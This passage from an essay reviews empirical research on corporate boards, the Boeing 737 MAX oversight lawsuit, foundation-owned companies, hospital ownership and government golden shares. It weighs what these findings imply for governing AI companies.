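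Share prices might fall when independent directors die because those directors are more able. Nguyen and Nielsen accounted for this by studying people who sat on several boards and were independent on some but not others. When such a person dies, all the companies lose the same talent, so a difference in their share price reactions has to come from something else, most likely the director's independence. *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a blog post about the research, reports a fall of about 5%, based on only 30 such directors, and a larger fall when the current chief executive had not appointed the director. Thirty directors are too few to make the exact figure reliable, but the direction fits the rest of the evidence.

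Investors value well-connected independent directors more than others. *Powerful Independent Directors*, by Fogel, Ma and Morck, finds that share prices fell when an independent director with many connections to other directors died, but did not fall significantly when other independent directors died. They attribute this to well-connected directors getting more information and having their objections taken more seriously by executives. A trustee with a good reputation in public life but few contacts in the industry may lack both advantages.

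These price changes measure investors' expectations about their own returns. Investors may have expected an independent director to stop a foolish acquisition or an excessive pay package, but the price doesn't show whether that director would also have stopped a profitable product that put the public at risk.

### Outsiders required by law

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied the effect of adding outsiders to boards that had not chosen to add them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. The stock exchanges then required most boards to have an independent majority. Some companies already met these rules, while others had to change their boards.

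Duchin and colleagues first identified the companies that would have broken the audit committee rule in 2000, two years before it existed. These companies made up 36% of the sample, and between 2000 and 2005 they raised their proportion of independent directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. The researchers then compared changes in performance with only the part of the change in the board predicted by whether a company would have broken the rule in 2000. This keeps the result from being distorted by companies that added outsiders because they were struggling or thriving. The method works only if breaking the future rule in 2000 had no effect on later performance except through the board.

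On average, adding outsiders had no clear effect. But Duchin and colleagues also ranked companies by how hard it was for outsiders to learn about them, using the number of stock analysts who followed the company, how far wrong the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the analysts disagreed. They turned these into an index, C, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). In the 2007 draft, raising the proportion of independent directors by ten points, which is one more outsider on a ten-person board, changed return on assets by about

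6.3 − 3.4C percentage points.

Return on assets rose by 2.9 points at companies that were easy to understand and fell by 3.9 points at companies that were hard to understand. At companies in between, the effect was −0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Tobin's Q rose by 19% at the easy-to-understand companies and fell by 31% at the hard-to-understand ones. Duchin and colleagues kept the main conclusion in the version they published in 2010.

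The pattern matches the theory well, but the effects are so large that they are hard to believe. One extra independent director on a board of ten seems unlikely to cost a company almost a third of its market value. Companies with too few independent directors in 2000 may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their performance after the dot-com crash. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), which calls the evidence on these rules "limited and contested", describes a useful check based on companies that complied without replacing anyone, because the new definition of independence let them relabel existing directors. If performance changed as much at those companies as at companies that recruited new directors, the new directors were not the cause.

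The index measures how well analysts can predict profits, not how hard it is for a director to judge the safety of a model. A company with steady sales and a hundred analysts would count as easy to understand even if nobody outside it could tell whether its products were safe. Results based on the index therefore don't show that independent boards will do badly at AI companies, even though AI products are about as hard for an outsider to understand as any.

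A company can also make it easier for independent directors to learn about its business. Executives can agree to disclose more, and the board can hire its own experts. When choosing directors, companies do not seem to have paid much attention to how hard they are to understand. Duchin and colleagues found that the proportion of independent directors was only about three percentage points lower at companies that outsiders found hard to understand.

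Giving independent directors more supervisory work also has a drawback. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied companies where most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees. These boards supervised better: they overpaid executives less, were more likely to replace a chief executive over poor results, and allowed less manipulation of earnings. But they gave weaker advice on strategy, much as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict.

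### Banks in the financial crisis

Bank failures hurt many people who own no bank shares, so the financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested boards on something closer to public safety. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries. Firms with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis, apparently because those boards raised more new capital, which moved wealth from existing shareholders to the firms' lenders.

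For example, suppose a bank owes its lenders $100, and its assets are equally likely to turn out to be worth $120 or $80. The shareholders will get $20 or nothing, so their shares are worth $10. The lenders will get $100 or $80, so their loans are worth $90. Now the board raises $10 from new shareholders and keeps it in cash. The assets will be worth $130 or $90, which makes all the shares together worth $15 and the loans worth $95. The new shareholders will want shares worth the $10 they put in, so the old shareholders are left with $5, having lost $5 to the lenders.

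Erkens and colleagues measured shareholders' losses, and by that usual measure the independent boards performed badly. But some of those losses may have been the public's gain. The bank in the example is safer because in the bad case it falls $10 short instead of $20, and when a bank can't pay its depositors, a deposit insurer or the taxpayer often does. This is the best evidence in this literature that independent directors will act against shareholders' immediate interest, but it doesn't establish why they did. They may have cared about the bank's survival, or feared lawsuits and regulators. Directors who act out of fear of regulators might be less careful where there are none.

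An earlier version of *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, with a slightly larger sample, also reports that more independent boards were more likely to hold chief executives to account by replacing them after large losses.

The information a board receives before losses occur may matter more than its independence. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Better-run banks may have been more likely to choose direct reporting, so this is weaker evidence than a rule change requiring it would provide. Still, it suggests a cheap reform that any company could adopt, whoever appoints its directors.

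### Protecting the board from shareholders

Unhappy shareholders can remove even directors who are independent of executives. Companies can protect directors from removal in several ways, and economists have argued for twenty years over whether these protections help.

The most studied arrangement is the staggered board. Shareholders normally elect every director each year. On a staggered board of nine, they elect only three a year, so a hostile buyer must win seats at two annual meetings to get a majority. In Delaware, shareholders normally can't remove such directors early without cause. A staggered board combined with a poison pill can delay a takeover by more than a year. OpenAI's yearly limit on how many directors its other shareholders may remove works similarly.

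Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen, in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, and argued that the staggered boards were at least partly responsible. But companies with low share prices may be more likely to want staggered boards, because they fear a takeover. To address this, Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), followed companies over time as they adopted or gave up staggered boards. They found no evidence that a staggered board lowered a company's value, and found that value rose at companies that did a lot of research or depended heavily on the loyalty of workers, suppliers and customers. They argued that such companies need to promise that a new owner won't abandon long projects or break commitments. Following companies over time is a better method,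 but companies also choose when to change their boards, so neither study settles whether staggered boards affect value.

Studies of innovation have also reached opposite conclusions. *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (Julian Atanassov, 2013) compared companies in American states that passed laws against hostile takeovers with companies in states that did not. Protected companies went on to produce fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less often. *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian, 2018) compared companies whose shareholders narrowly voted to remove a takeover defence with those whose shareholders narrowly voted to keep it. Companies where 49% and 51% voted for removal are probably fairly similar. The study found that protection increased innovation, especially in companies that outsiders found hard to understand.

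Chemmanur and Tian's method is the more convincing of the two for companies with close votes, because many companies already had defences of their own when states passed their laws. Their result also fits the idea that shareholders who can't judge a long research project may punish the managers for it. But patents are a poor measure of good judgment about danger. A protected board at an AI company might use its freedom to test models longer or to build more powerful ones faster.

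Dual-class shares protect founders more completely. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in *Extreme Governance* (2010) that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits and less when insiders had more of the votes. Founders who control the votes but own little of the company leave most of the cost of their mistakes to others. Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste later found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* that investors pay extra for dual-class companies when they first list, but that this premium fades as the companies age. Investors seem to trust a founder's vision for a while. This gives some support to ending founders' special votes after a fixed number of years, although here too the researchers were measuring value to shareholders.

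### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing directors who counted as independent knew very little about the safety of the 737 MAX, the company's main product. In October 2018 a new MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The plane's large engines tended to tip its nose up, so Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and pilots knew almost nothing about MCAS. It forced the plane down in both crashes.

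Boeing's stockholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court. To win, they had to show not just gross negligence but bad faith, either because the directors had made no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or because they had ignored its warnings. Judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the case against the directors proceed on both grounds. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the ruling as part of a series in which independent directors faced possible personal liability over product safety.

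Zurn was deciding whether to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to accept the stockholders' well-supported allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. The directors later stressed in a *Motion for Clarification* that the record was only partial. Still, the stockholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of company documents, and Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any document helpful to the directors would have been among them if it existed.

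On those facts, none of the board's five committees was responsible for plane safety. The audit committee handled risk, but it concentrated on finance and never discussed the safety of the MAX between the start of its development and its grounding. When the board approved the plane in August 2011, no director asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. The directors asked about schedules, engine options and contract penalties, then left the rest to the chief executive. Many of them were political insiders or had backgrounds in finance.

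Boeing's employees knew much more than its directors. Engineers asked in 2015 whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and an internal analysis concluded that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. In 2018 a manager at the MAX factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. An internal board of middle managers reviewed safety concerns, but it did not report to the directors, and none of these warnings reached them.

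The directors could not blame the lack of a reporting system for what they did after the first crash, because by then newspapers were reporting on MCAS. Within days of the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the board that the plane was safe and suggested that the Indonesian airline's crew and repair shop were at fault. The board first met about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, on a call that Muilenburg described as optional. At a two-day meeting in December, it set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash along with other matters. In February, two weeks before the second crash, the directors postponed any investigation until the regulators had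 finished theirs.

Some of the strongest evidence against Boeing's directors came from one of them, Arthur Collins. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that when he served on the board of Medtronic, a medical device company, every meeting had begun with product safety, before finance. Zurn took this as a sign that the directors knew what a board should be doing. Collins had the experience and the legal power to ask for safety reports years earlier, but as far as the record shows, he didn't.

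The board could not reasonably rely on the regulator to do this work, either. Directors pointed out that they had followed the FAA's certification of the plane, but a Boeing pilot had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the FAA often let Boeing regulate itself. Both here and in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues did their study, the company being checked had too much influence over what the checker saw, though in different ways.

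The company changed its oversight of safety a good deal after the second crash. In April 2019 the board set up a committee on airplane policies, and the head of safety for commercial planes addressed the directors for the first time. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and in September a safety organisation to investigate employees' concerns, including complaints of undue pressure. However, the chair of the April committee was the only director present at more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions.

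The directors settled the lawsuit in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Under the terms, described by Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, the law firm that represented the stockholders, Boeing agreed to:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with such knowledge
- write into its bylaws that the chief executive may not also chair the board
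- require its chief safety and compliance officers to report to the Aerospace Safety Committee
- run a five-year ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns

None of these terms made the directors more independent of investors. They mostly gave the board more expertise and better information.

The settlement also shows that directors answer to the company and its stockholders. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the dead and their families, but the lawsuit was over the billions of dollars that the company and its stockholders had lost. Insurers paid the whole $237.5 million to Boeing, as the shareholder advisory firm ISS noted. The families had to seek compensation elsewhere, including from a $500 million fund that Boeing agreed to create in a deal with the US Department of Justice.

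Stockholders sued again over later safety problems, but in August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed all their claims, as Nelles, Traps and colleagues report. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the company's records now showed that the board closely monitored essential operations and had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. That was enough under Delaware law, so Zurn did not have to decide whether the board's actions had made passengers safer.

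## Companies and hospitals controlled by foundations and charities

Boeing's stockholders could sue the directors and could have voted them out. The people who control some of northern Europe's largest companies face neither threat. Separate foundations, which have no owners, control the Danish brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. If control by people with no financial stake led to bad management, we should see it in these companies.

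### How a foundation controls a company

Founders usually give their controlling shares to the foundation late in their careers, and under Danish law they cannot take them back. They also write the foundation's charter, in which they typically instruct its board to keep the company going on a sound basis and give spare profits to charity.

The founder picks the foundation's first board members, who usually choose their own successors. Some charters, however, reserve seats for the founder's descendants or let an outside body fill them. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882.

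Foundations often hold a larger percentage of a company's votes than of its shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes at Novo Nordisk but only about a quarter of the shares. Bosch, the German engineering company, separates votes from shares almost completely, in an arrangement similar to Anthropic's but much older. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares and has no votes, while a trust with almost no shares casts about 93% of the votes.

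Board members of Danish foundations receive a fixed fee. In Hansmann and Thomsen's data, it averaged about $13,600 a year, compared with about $42,200 for directors of listed companies that no foundation controls. One in ten foundation board members received nothing. The foundation board members' average age was 64, so few of them could have been using the position to get a better job.

A Danish government authority only checks that the foundations follow the law and their charters, and it cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace board members for gross violations, but running a company badly does not count as one. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, in which someone had set up a foundation to evade creditors. Private citizens generally cannot sue a foundation's board for mismanagement. These boards have about as much discretion as the law can give, and very little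 accountability. If Fama and Jensen are right about who notices waste, the companies these boards control should perform poorly.

### Do foundation-owned companies perform worse?

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he compared companies among Denmark's 300 largest between 1982 and 1992 and was surprised to find that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with roughly 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) looked beyond Denmark at 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020, and matched each of the 97 foundation-owned ones to others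 of similar size in the same industry.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity, large Danish companies, 1982–1992 | 11.4% | 10.9% (dispersed investors), 11.3% (families) |
| Return on equity, Danish companies, 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets, Danish companies, 2003–2012 | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated chance of lasting more than 40 years, Danish companies | 30% | 10% |
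| Return on assets, listed companies worldwide, 2001–2020 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Tobin's Q, listed companies worldwide, 2001–2020 | 1.63 | 1.32 |

The Danish differences in return on equity are too small to distinguish from chance. Profits at foundation-owned companies varied less from year to year, and the companies borrowed less. Thomsen and colleagues also found that managers left foundation-owned companies less often, after adjusting for the number of managers at each company. That difference disappeared after a year of losses. After such a year, foundation-owned companies lost more managers than family companies did, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss their own members.

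The evidence on research spending is weak because the Danish data recorded only whether a company reported any research costs, and few unlisted companies did. On a broader investment score that included research, foundation-owned companies scored slightly above companies in general, level with family companies and below other large companies.

The survival figures exaggerate the effect of foundation ownership. A founder typically sets up a foundation when the company is about 30 years old, so a company that fails after five years counts as an ordinary company, even if its founder had always meant to leave it to a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues partly deal with this by looking only at companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, against 30% of the foundation-owned ones. But a company also counted as gone if another company bought it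 and stopped running it as a separate business. Foundations rarely sell, which explains some of the difference.

The profit comparisons have a similar problem. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish companies that are for sale, which removes them from the Danish stock exchange and from the data. This makes foundation-owned companies look better.

The most serious difficulty is that founders choose whether to set up a foundation. An entrepreneur with a failing business has little reason to create one, and one who cares about the company's long-term future probably ran it cautiously before giving it away. Schröder and Thomsen accept that the choice is not random, but they doubt that it explains their results. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and unusually high profits normally fade within about five. Companies that had belonged to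 foundations for more than 45 years did better than those with newer foundations, the opposite of what an initial advantage that faded would produce. Foundation-owned companies also lost less of their market value than similar companies during the financial crisis.

These arguments make it unlikely that a founder's good timing fully explains these companies' success, but they don't rule out other kinds of selection. A foundation whose company did badly for decades would probably have lost control of it or seen it drop off the stock exchange, so the old foundations that remain are partly selected for success. A company that came through the crisis well because it had little debt may owe its low debt to a cautious founder. Schröder and Thomsen say that they have not shown a general causal effect. The safest conclusion is that a company can do well for a very long time without any investor in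 control.

Nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the project behind the survival study. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) left this out of the original paper and disclosed it in a *Corrigendum*. The Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations helped fund the 2025 paper. A good deal of the evidence in favour of foundation ownership comes from one group of researchers with support from the foundations they study, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

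Two findings are more relevant to public safety than profits are. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership was associated with a larger advantage in the life sciences, where customers struggle to judge quality. Hansmann's theory of nonprofits predicts this, but few of the 97 companies can have been in that industry, so one very successful company, such as Novo Nordisk, might account for much of the result. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings depend heavily on companies' own disclosures and are a poor guide to how a company would handle a rare disaster.

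### Distance between the foundation and the company

Foundations vary widely in how closely they are tied to their companies. In some, the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no office of its own. In others, a separate group supervises the company from a distance. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier version of Hansmann and Thomsen's research, called this separation "managerial distance". It is the closest thing in existing research to a measure of how independent a mission guardian is from the executives it oversees.

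Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and gave each foundation one point for each of these features:

- no more than two members of its board also sit on the company's board
- private investors own some of the company
- some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
- its office is at a different address from the company's
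- its charter states a general charitable purpose

The maximum score is five, because outside shares cannot be both private and listed. Companies whose foundations scored zero had an average return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) of 3.3%, compared with 12.6% for those whose foundations scored five. After allowing for size, age, industry and year, each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a large difference when the average return is 5%.

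The results for overlapping boards are more interesting, because the relationship is not a straight line.

| Share of the foundation's board drawn from the company's directors and executives | Share of the sample | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25–50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50–75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75–99% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

Foundations did best when one or two people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this overlap makes the foundation independent but informed. Directors supervise themselves when the boards are identical, but when no one sits on both, the foundation may know too little about the company to supervise it well, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

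This may be right, but it rests on few companies, since 7% of 110 is about eight and 16% is about 18. A few very profitable companies could produce most of the peak, and Hansmann and Thomsen agree that the gaps are too large to be caused by board structure alone. A profitable company can more easily list its shares, rent a separate office for its foundation and attract outsiders to its board.

Hansmann and Thomsen make a reasonable case that foundations' structure accounts for at least part of the difference in profit. Foundation boards mostly reflected family circumstances and the founder's friendships, and nobody seems to have chosen them with profitability in mind. Foundations' scores in 1998 predicted their companies' profits in 2003–2008, whereas companies' profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. But the relationship disappeared when they compared each company only with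 itself over time. Few foundations changed their structure during those five years, so that test had little chance of finding an effect, but the result still depends on comparisons between different companies.

The odds that a company would replace its chief executive in a given year were about 1.6 times higher for each extra point of separation, and the effect was strongest at companies doing badly. This is probably because a board of outsiders finds it easier to dismiss someone than a board of colleagues does. But more separation did not always help. Companies whose foundations employed their own chief executive earned about 2.8 percentage points less, other things equal, possibly because a full-time foundation executive grows attached to the company.

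Denmark's foundation-owned banks suggest that a foundation can supervise a company poorly when the same people sit on both boards. A 1988 law let savings associations become foundation-controlled companies, but required most of the foundation's board to come from the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and Hansmann and Thomsen report that critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011. Overlapping boards may not be the whole explanation, because the banks also had no admired founder whose legacy the directors might want to protect.

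All of this evidence is about how well a foundation's board pursues profit. An AI company's guardian must be willing to give up profit, and a board that can spot a weak chief executive may or may not be able to spot a dangerous product. But both jobs require getting reliable information from executives without depending on them. When OpenAI adopted its new structure in October 2025, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which would have put it near the bottom of the table above.

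### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and Tata

A foundation's board can make a bad decision, and others can stop it from carrying out a good one. The best-known American case is the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust has controlled for about a century. The trust supports a school for needy children that Milton Hershey founded. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they would sell their controlling stake because most of the trust's money was in one company. Klick and Sitkoff record that Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would harm the local community and won a temporary court order against it. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65.

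Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate that stopping the sale of the Hershey Company destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Capital Research Center later described this as the Milton Hershey School's own loss, but the figure covers all shareholders, and the school's trust owned only part of the company.

Hansmann and Thomsen object that Klick and Sitkoff generalise from a single event, and that Hershey outperformed its industry over the surrounding four years, as it did over the 35 years or so up to 2012. This is a fair defence of the company's management, but it doesn't really answer the point about the sale, because a well-run company can still be worth more to a buyer. A better objection is that the share price doesn't reflect harm to people who aren't shareholders. A buyer might have paid extra because it planned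 to close factories, and the price would have reflected the savings but not the harm to the town. Klick and Sitkoff's estimate of what shareholders lost is therefore a poor guide to whether the attorney general was wrong.

The attorney general was a strange person to have the final say. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which is very critical of him and the courts, describes his argument that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. On that theory, an official could overrule trustees for the benefit of almost anyone, including voters. Yet few other people could have challenged the trustees. When the school's alumni tried, a court ruled that they had no right to sue. Elected attorneys general also supervise the OpenAI Foundation, so the same weakness could matter there.

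The trustees who wanted to sell had no personal stake in the company and seem to have been thinking of the school. They were responsible for protecting its mission, but when they tried to use their judgment, they lost to the official meant to hold them accountable.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2025 the company was losing market share in American obesity drugs to Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies, and its share price had fallen sharply. It replaced its chief executive that summer. In October its chair and the six other independent directors said they would leave because they could not agree with the foundation about how far and how fast to change the board. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation and ran Novo Nordisk until 2016, then became the company's chair too. He complained that the old board had reacted too slowly to the company's American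 problems, according to Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans*. In February 2026 the company nominated two experienced pharmaceutical executives as directors.

This is good evidence against the idea that a foundation will sit quietly while its company declines. It also shows how much control a foundation can have, since the other shareholders owned about three-quarters of the company but could not have outvoted it. Sørensen's double role is within Hansmann and Thomsen's limit of two shared members, but he now chairs both boards. If the new strategy fails, the foundation's board will have to judge its own chair, and nobody outside the board can easily make it do so.

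A subtler problem arises when former colleagues end up overseeing one another. Novo Nordisk's former chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, will chair the drug company Lundbeck, as Jæger (2026) reported in *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*. His former finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will run the Lundbeck Foundation, which has a large stake in that company, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). Knudsen will therefore help to oversee a company whose chair used to be his boss. An index that counts shared board members would not detect this tie. Such ties tend to form in small industries, and few people understand frontier AI well enough to supervise it, so the people who oversee it are likely to know the executives too.

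The charities that control the Indian conglomerate Tata choose their own trustees. When the trustees disagreed, no shareholder vote could settle the dispute, and one faction won by deciding who would remain a trustee. The Tata Trusts own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the group's holding company. Ratan Tata, who had led the trusts for decades, died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata succeeded him as chair. In September 2025 four trustees voted against keeping another trustee, Vijay Singh, as one of the trusts' representatives on the Tata Sons board, and Singh resigned from that board. Senior government ministers met the group's leaders the following month. A few weeks later, Noel Tata and two allies refused to renew the term of Mehli Mistry, one of the four.

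Thomsen, who generally favours foundation ownership, concedes that its success depends heavily on the people in charge, because boards with this much freedom can lack transparency and proper oversight. To reduce this risk, European lawyers have proposed a model law on such foundations, described by the foundation network Philea (2026). The law would require at least three board members, disclosure of dealings with related parties and supervision of the companies the foundation owns. Countries could adopt all or part of it and choose their own type of supervisor.

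### Hospitals and nursing homes

Research on medical care measures deaths instead of profits, and deaths are closer to what people fear from AI companies. Under Hansmann's theory, hospitals with shareholders should provide worse care, because patients can rarely judge their treatment.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates of private for-profit and private not-for-profit hospitals* (Devereaux and colleagues, 2002) combined 15 studies of American hospitals, covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, adults had a 2% higher risk of death in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 3.8%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would die in a nonprofit hospital, about 102 would die in a for-profit one, a small difference for any one patient that adds up to many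 deaths across a country.

None of these studies assigned hospitals to owners at random. For-profit companies choose where to open hospitals and which ones to buy, and billing records are an imperfect measure of how sick patients are. Following hospitals that change owners avoids some of these problems. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, and their death rates did not change relative to the others. Either ownership matters less than the earlier studies suggested, or hospitals keep their old practices for some years after a sale.

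The results for nursing homes are more worrying. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them within a few years. These homes tended to admit healthier patients, so simply comparing them with other homes would have been misleading. The study instead relied on people's tendency to choose a home near where they live. Two similar patients may go to different kinds of home just because one lives closer to a home owned by a private equity firm.

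Private equity ownership, measured this way, raised short-stay patients' risk of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by about 10%. The researchers estimated that this caused about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. Most American nursing homes already had for-profit owners, so the study mainly shows what happens when the pressure for profit gets stronger, and it can't show how well a charity would have run the same homes. After the purchases, homes cut the time nursing staff spent with patients, although public spending per patient rose.

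## Golden shares and government vetoes

A golden share is a special share that lets a government overrule a company on certain decisions. The company's charter lists the decisions that need the holder's consent. Foundations answer to almost nobody, whereas voters in a democracy can at least remove the government.

Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a consultancy report for the European Commission, divides governments' special powers into two types. One type controls who owns the company, for example through a cap on any investor's stake or a veto on takeovers. The other controls what managers do, through a veto on strategic decisions or the right to appoint a director. Ministers usually exercise these powers. Some golden shares expire on a set date, and others last until the government gives them up or a court strikes them down.

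The British government made golden shares popular when it sold off state companies in the 1980s. It still holds special shares in the engine maker Rolls-Royce and the defence company BAE Systems. Both companies' rules stop any foreign investor from holding more than 15% of the votes. The government's share in the car maker Jaguar was due to expire at the end of 1990, but ministers gave it up a year early so that Ford could buy the company.

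Other countries also adopted golden shares. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) covers 141 companies that developed countries had privatised by the end of 1996. Four years later, the government was still the largest shareholder in 30% of them, and it controlled 62.4% if golden shares are counted. So in about a third of the companies, the government relied on golden shares without being the largest shareholder. This is a generous definition of control, since a government that can only block a takeover has little say in how the company operates.

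### The European rulings

European Union law guarantees the free movement of capital, so investors in one member country must be able to buy into companies in another without unjustified obstacles. The Commission argued that golden shares broke this rule. People are less likely to invest in a company if a minister can stop them from gaining influence over it, even when the same restriction applies to domestic investors. The European Court of Justice agreed in most of the cases it heard.

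A government could still defend a golden share if it protected something essential and went no further than necessary. In June 2002 the court decided two cases about energy supplies on the same day. It ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because the government had not said on what grounds it would refuse consent. It upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies because ministers could object only to particular decisions and had to act within a fixed time and give reasons that a judge could review.

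The next year the court ruled against Britain's share in BAA, which ran the country's largest airports. Britain gave up that share in October 2003 and its shares in National Grid, ScottishPower and other companies in May 2004, according to Oxera's *Shares in privatised companies*. The Belgian version is probably the best model for a veto over a technology company, because it lets ministers act in an emergency but makes it harder for them to use the veto for bargaining.

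### Effects on companies

Golden shares, like foundations, are hard to evaluate because the companies that have them are unusual to begin with. Oxera compared six companies that had been subject to special government rights, including Volkswagen and BAA, with similar companies that had not. Some of the six did worse, especially in their operations, and others did better on some financial measures. Most of the comparison companies operated in other countries under different regulators, and Oxera called the result inconclusive. It put more weight on an earlier study of a large international sample, which found that golden shares were associated with weaker long-run share price performance.

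Oxera found a clearer effect in Britain's electricity and water industries, where golden shares stopped anyone from controlling more than 15% of a company's votes until 1995. Within two years after the government gave up those shares, 11 of the 12 regional electricity companies had merged or had a new owner. The first bid for a water company came after two months. Buyers paid well above the market price, and shares also rose at companies that had received no bid.

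This is strong evidence that a cap on ownership keeps buyers away. Such a cap would stop the bidder in Hart and Zingales's example, who buys a clean company to make it dirty, but it also protects bad managers from being replaced. Oxera did not try to measure the benefits to the public in any detail, and the Commission was taking governments to court over golden shares when it ordered the report. The British result also provides little evidence about vetoes over management decisions, the kind a guardian of AI safety would need. Oxera points out that the effect of those vetoes depends on how well the government uses them.

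In an earlier working paper, *Reluctant privatization* (2006), Bortolotti and Faccio found that companies under more government control did not have lower market valuations. That conflicts with Oxera's conclusion that special rights tend to hurt performance, and I don't know how to reconcile the two without better data on why governments kept control of some companies and gave it up in others.

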